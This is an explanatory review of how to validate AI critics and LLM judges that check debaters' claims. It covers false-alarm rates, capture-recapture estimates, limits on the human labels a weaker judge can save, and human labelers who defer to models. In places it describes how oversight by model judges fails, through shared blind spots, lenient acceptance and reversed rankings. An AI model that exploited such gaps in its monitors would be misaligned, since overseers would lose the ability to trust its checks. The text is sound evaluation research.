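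Measuring the false-alarm rate requires claims known to be true. It is safer to verify these claims one by one than to rely on a text's good reputation. Bayer found errors in 28 of 31 articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated among its best. Researchers who treated those articles as error-free would have recorded every correct flag as a false alarm. In the surgery part of *FindTheFlaws*, by contrast, experts labelled individual sentences, and the models' test included 1,245 correct sentences and 568 flawed ones. Researchers can use a dataset like this to measure both recall and the false-alarm rate.

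The critic should read each text several times, using the same model version and instructions each time. Bianchi and colleagues ran their system three times on each paper with planted errors and averaged the recall. Averaging is appropriate if the published count will come from a single run. If the count will instead pool flags from several runs, the rates should be measured on pooled flags too.

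Finally, the estimate needs an interval that reflects uncertainty in both the number of flags and the critic's error rates. Suppose a critic flags 500 of a debater's 2,000 claims over 50 debates. In a validation test on the same debater's claims, it flags 60 of 80 false claims and 10 of 80 true ones. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimate of 8 errors per debate, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 11.7 by the method Lee and colleagues recommend.

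Running the critic on more debates would hardly narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having tested it on only 80 true claims. With 320 true claims and the same false-alarm rate, the interval would narrow to between 5.5 and 10.6. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then using the results to decide how many more right and wrong items to label.

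Their interval treats each claim as independent, but errors in one debate may be related, for example when a debater relies on a bad source throughout. Fiedler estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data in units that match the evaluation's design. Here that would mean resampling whole debates, which usually gives a wider and more realistic interval.

### Estimating the total from two critics' overlap

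When nobody knows how many errors a text contains, the overlap between two critics' findings offers another estimate. Suppose one critic finds 12 real errors and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The first critic caught 6 of the second's 10, or 60%. If it catches 60% of all the errors, its 12 findings imply a total of 20:

estimated errors = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the critics found 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. This method is called capture–recapture, and ecologists use it to estimate animal populations from animals they catch twice. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces its use in software inspection to Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects each inspector found as a separate capture. The paper also gives Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. Here, that version gives an estimated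 total of 19.4 errors.

The method assumes that one critic is no more likely to find an error when the other has found it. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) makes the same independence assumption for two human inspectors. AI critics probably violate it. If the transcript contained another 10 errors that neither critic could recognise, the counts would still be 12, 10 and 6, and the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 30.

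Estimating the total number of errors from the overlap between two critics gives a figure that is further below the true total when the critics miss more errors. Suppose a text has 100 errors and the critics' misses have a correlation of 0.26, the cross-family average for factual claims reported earlier. If each critic finds 80 errors, about 68 will be the same, and the estimate will be 94. If each finds only 50, about 31.5 will be the same, and the estimate will be 79. The overlap is therefore least reliable when many errors are missed, which is when an estimate of the remainder would be most useful.

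False alarms instead raise the estimate. If each critic in the original example also raised 4 false alarms that the other did not, the estimate would be 16 × 14 / 6, or about 37. Ecologists have the same problem when they misread a genetic sample and record a "ghost" animal that can never be caught again. Counting two differently worded flags for the same error as separate errors also raises the estimate, because it reduces the apparent overlap. Anyone using the formula therefore has to remove false alarms and check the matching first.

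A person and a model may check a text better together than two models would. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that models assessing cancer research tended to name similar limitations to one another, while experts generally named different ones. Gusev also found that two reviews flagged as AI-generated overlapped more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Greater overlap does not prove that the models share blind spots, since two excellent critics would also find many of the same errors. But a person who checks the text before seeing the model's list is more likely to notice errors that models tend to miss.

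## How much human checking is needed, and how far it can be trusted

Checking a critic's flags by hand is slow, so researchers often ask other models to confirm them. Agreement from those models cannot prove that a judge is reliable, even though it makes the critic's findings look well supported. The check is still useful for finding unreliable judges, since disagreement can prove that a judge is unreliable.

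*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) explains how disagreement between judges limits how accurate they can be. Suppose two judges mark the same 100 claims true or false and disagree on 30. One of them is wrong each time, so at least one judge has made 15 or more mistakes and is at most 85% accurate. If they agree on all 100 claims, their accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

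*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this reasoning to build an alarm that needs no labels. A user who requires 90% accuracy would know that at least one of the two judges falls short, though not which. The alarm never goes off wrongly, but it doesn't go off when both judges make the same mistakes. Checking a single model for contradictions has the same weakness. A model that accepts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them, but a consistent false belief produces no contradiction, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* points out.

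Combining several models' verdicts does not produce a reliable "ground truth". In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four OpenAI models tried to identify the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong. The two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often than with GPT-5.5 or o3, and those two older models tended to choose later steps or report no mistake. A combined label would therefore depend on how many models of each kind were on the panel.

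Labels described as human can also come mostly from a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of 54 code directories, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The paper describes this as a weakness, since most of its agreement figures compare one model with another.

### Judging questions the judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much a judge depends on already knowing the answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each. Another 40 questions, on mathematics and reasoning, came from MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark. Experts marked six models' responses, and five of the models judged the same responses with and without a human-written reference answer.

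The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the experts when marking one response at a time, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It separates questions the judge had answered correctly itself from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: human reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Answered wrongly: human reference |
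|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had got wrong themselves. Those questions may have been harder to mark, but difficulty cannot be the main explanation, because the same judges marked the same responses much better when they were given the answer. Letting GPT-4o use its own answer as the reference did not help.

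The reference has to be correct, but a person does not have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average agreement with the experts was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which experts had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. People can save time by verifying a model's answers instead of writing their own, but an unverified answer can make the judges less reliable than giving them no reference.

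These models were from 2024 or early 2025. Newer ones can answer more questions, so there will be fewer they cannot judge. But someone using a critic in a debate usually doesn't know which claims the critic cannot judge.

### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

The statistical corrections in the previous section combine a small human-labelled sample with many model verdicts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many human labels this can save. If *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct labels, then:

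label multiplier ≤ 1 / (1 − *r*²)

Dorner and colleagues prove that *r*² is at most 0.5 when the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the answers of the model it judges. The multiplier then cannot exceed 2, so the judge reduces the number of labels needed by at most half. With a multiplier of 2, 500 labels and an unlimited supply of model verdicts are as informative as 1,000 labels alone.

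In an invented example, a debater makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. Three critics each classify 900 of the claims correctly, so each is as accurate as the debater.

| Critic | False claims flagged, out of 100 | True claims flagged, out of 900 | Most labels it can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Finds half the errors | 50 | 50 | 20% |
| Finds every error | 100 | 100 | 44% |

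Even the critic that finds every error raises one false alarm for each real error, so a person still has to check which flags are right. If the debater made fewer errors and the critic stayed equally accurate, the largest possible reduction in human checking would approach 50%.

The proof assumes that people label a random sample, that the estimate is right on average, and that the judge agrees with the correct labels at least half the time. A judge that is more accurate than the debater can save more human labeling. If it makes half as many mistakes, the limit on the saving rises from a half to three-quarters. A judge is most likely to have this advantage when checking is much easier than answering, for example when the critic has a reliable source and the debater worked from memory.

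In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible multiplier was almost always below 2, and often far below. With yes-or-no verdicts, the only exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

A judge that knows less than the debaters can also rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge has 20 false beliefs about a subject. Debater A shares all of them, while Debater B is right on 15 of those points. When the debaters discuss these points, the judge flags 15 of B's true statements as errors and none of A's false ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that, on true-or-false questions, if every model is right wherever the judge is right and also corrects some of the judge's mistakes, the judge ranks the models in exactly the reverse order.

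Even a judge that agrees with the correct labels 90% of the time can overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10, so it could rank the two in the wrong order when their true scores differ by almost 20 points.

### Correcting fourteen agreeable judges

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested a correction on feedback for 366 faulty Python programs written by secondary-school students. Fourteen models wrote the feedback, and each then judged every model's feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models.

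Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. All 14 judges missed the same items, about a quarter of the invalid feedback, so no way of combining their votes would have caught those.

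A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, while rejecting any item that at least four judges objected to caught 30.9%. This "minority veto" estimated the share of valid feedback from each of the six models to within 2.8 percentage points, but Jain and colleagues needed the human labels to choose the threshold of four.

Their regression instead estimates how lenient each judge is. It uses the same quantities as the formula for verifier gain: the share of a model's output that is right (*a*), and the shares of right and wrong output that a judge accepts (*t* and *m*):

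share accepted = *at* + (1 − *a*)*m*

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of a new model's feedback. If it accepts 97% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback, about 91% of the new model's feedback is valid. If it instead accepts only 25% of invalid feedback, about 97% of the new model's feedback is valid. The 95% acceptance rate alone can't show which estimate is correct, so someone has to measure how often the judge accepts feedback that people have labelled valid or invalid.

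With 14 models judging 14 models, there are 196 acceptance rates and 42 unknowns: one value of *a* for each model as a writer, and *t* and *m* for each as a judge. The regression fits these unknowns to the acceptance rates while keeping them close to the values measured from human labels. Without human labels, its maximum error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model's feedback made it about as accurate as the minority veto, and labels for five models reduced the error to 1.2 points, about half that of the best ensemble.

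The 1.2-point error is an average over six tests, each of which held out one of the six labelled models. It is less impressive than it sounds because the models were similarly accurate, with between 86.5% and 95.4% of their feedback valid. Predicting each held-out model's share of valid feedback from the plain average of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points on average.

The method also assumes that a judge treats every model's output alike, which Fiedler found untrue for biology answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a related correction that can let a judge's error rates vary between kinds of output. But people still have to label enough material to estimate those rates. Labelling five of the six models' feedback took Jain and colleagues an estimated 200 person-hours.

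### How many flags to check

To estimate the precision of a critic's flags, people can check a random sample. If the precision is about *p* and the estimate should be within *d* of the true value with 95% confidence, the sample needs about:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Estimating a precision near 0.6 to within 5 percentage points requires human checks of about 370 flags (3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025). For a margin of 10 points, about 93 are enough.

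A critic that raises 10 flags per debate would produce 370 flags in 37 debates, which would take about 62 hours to check at ten minutes each. Comparing the critic's precision on two debaters would require checking 370 flags for each, and the difference would still have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The validation procedure in the previous section also requires measuring recall and the false-alarm rate, which takes more labels.

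A second model could reduce this work somewhat. The limit of one half may not apply, because a model could easily be right about more than 60% of the flags. If it correctly classified 80% of the valid flags and 80% of the mistaken ones, the number of human checks could fall from 370 to about 240, according to the formula for the label multiplier.

### When the human labels are wrong

These calculations treat human labels as correct, but even a modest error rate in the labels can badly distort a critic's scores. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and the people checking them mislabel 10% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. They will label 180 claims false, but only 90 of those are false. A perfect critic that flags exactly the 100 false claims would appear to have a precision of 90% and a recall of 50%.

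Experts often disagree even on questions meant to have one clear answer. Krumdick and colleagues had three annotators mark each response against a reference answer. All three gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of responses. The researchers excluded another 14% as ambiguous because the annotators reached no consensus or were mostly unsure. The agreement figures above therefore describe judges on the clearer cases.

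Published answer keys also contain mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues checked GPT-4's reference answers to the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, so scoring judges against that key would have penalised some correct judgements.

Checking claims in long research reports is even harder. *DeepFact* (Huang, 2026) reports that PhD-level specialists working without help correctly labelled only 60.8% of a hidden set of verifiable claims. The study also tested a procedure in which a model that disagrees with a label has to submit evidence, and an auditor decides whether to change the label. After four rounds, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9%.

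This suggests experts are much better at settling a specific dispute than at labelling claims from scratch. But the procedure only reopens labels that a model disputes, so any mistake the experts and the model share stays in the answer key. The auditor also sees a model's argument, which could influence the decision.

### People who defer to the model

Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who could consult a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. This seemed to show that people could spot a stronger model's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested a simpler explanation for the results on the factual questions from MMLU, which is that people may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they did not.

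Accepting a model's answers could make a person more accurate even if they check none of them. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, getting about 55 right. A model answers 70% correctly. If the person answers the 40 and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, about 82 will be right, though the person has caught no errors outside what they already knew. As models learn more, fewer of their mistakes will fall within that knowledge.

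The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Conversations that led to right answers averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for wrong answers, and people did best when they did not consult the model. Both findings fit the simple strategy, but harder questions would also have led to longer conversations and more mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues then tested whether online research would help people judge a model's answers. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to investigate.

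Participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

These were non-specialists working in difficult fields, so an economist checking claims about inflation would probably do better. But a checker who sees a critic's flag before researching the claim could be influenced in the same way and confirm false alarms, which would make the critic's precision look too high. Mixing flagged and unflagged claims, and hiding which are which until the checker gives a verdict, would reduce this risk.

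### Claims on which experts differ

Annotators sometimes disagree for legitimate reasons, as when economists weigh conflicting studies of the minimum wage differently. If the majority verdict becomes the label, a critic that sides with the minority will be marked wrong. Claims like these need a separate label, such as "disputed", which also lets researchers score whether the critic recognises a dispute.

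Combining conflicting labels into one can also make a model look better than people. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, re-examined ratings of software work, including 400 programmers' notes describing code changes. People and GPT-4 rated how well each note explained the reason for the change. On the half of the notes that people disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63, while people's agreement with one another was 0.40.

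That comparison favours GPT-4 because it measures GPT-4 against the median of people's ratings, which smooths out individual quirks, but measures people against one another. When He and colleagues compared each person's ratings with the median of the others', agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

Selecting items on which two raters disagree creates a further bias, because those two will necessarily agree poorly and any rater not used in the selection will look better by comparison. When He and colleagues put a person in the model's place on summaries of code, that person appeared to outperform the other raters by even more than GPT-4-turbo had. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges. All these tasks involved rating quality, so the results are weak evidence of how well the same models know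 facts.

### Ground truth without human labels

There are good reasons not to rely on people. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human annotations may no longer be reliable ground truth in some settings, and that judges trained on them inherit their biases. Current models know more than most annotators about many subjects. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit also applies to people, so using crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they judge does little to reduce the number of expert labels needed.

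Many facts can be checked without new human judgement. A program can run code against tests, and a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof. A trusted document can settle what a report said or what an official statistic was. Researchers don't need people to label errors they planted themselves, because they know what they changed.

In a debate about the minimum wage, this would cover some claims much better than others.

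| Debater's claim | What can supply the label | What may still need a person |
|---|---|---|
| A rise from $10 to $12 an hour is 20% | A calculation | Nothing |
| Unemployment was 4% in a given month | Official statistics | Which measure the debater meant |
| A report contains a quoted sentence | A text search | Whether the quotation is misleading |
| A study found no job losses | The study itself | Whether the summary is fair |
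| Raising the minimum wage reduces employment | No single source | How to weigh conflicting studies |

People still have to choose the right test or source. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried, and a formal proof may establish something slightly different from what the debater claimed. Documents can also be ambiguous. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges the same evidence, every judge declined to give a verdict on some claims that human annotators had marked as supported or refuted. Some of the evidence may have been incomplete, so the judges were not necessarily wrong.

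Models also do not outperform experts on every task. *EuroExec* (2026) found that leading models fell short of expert judgement on business decisions, though it notes that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. A model that is more accurate than a human annotator may still be a worse check on another model if the two models make the same mistakes.

For claims with a definite answer, a practical compromise is to let a model propose labels with evidence and have people audit them. The audit should include a random sample of labels that no model disputes, because mistakes the models share would remain there. If experts checked 300 such labels and found none wrong, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the undisputed labels were wrong, provided their checks were reliable.
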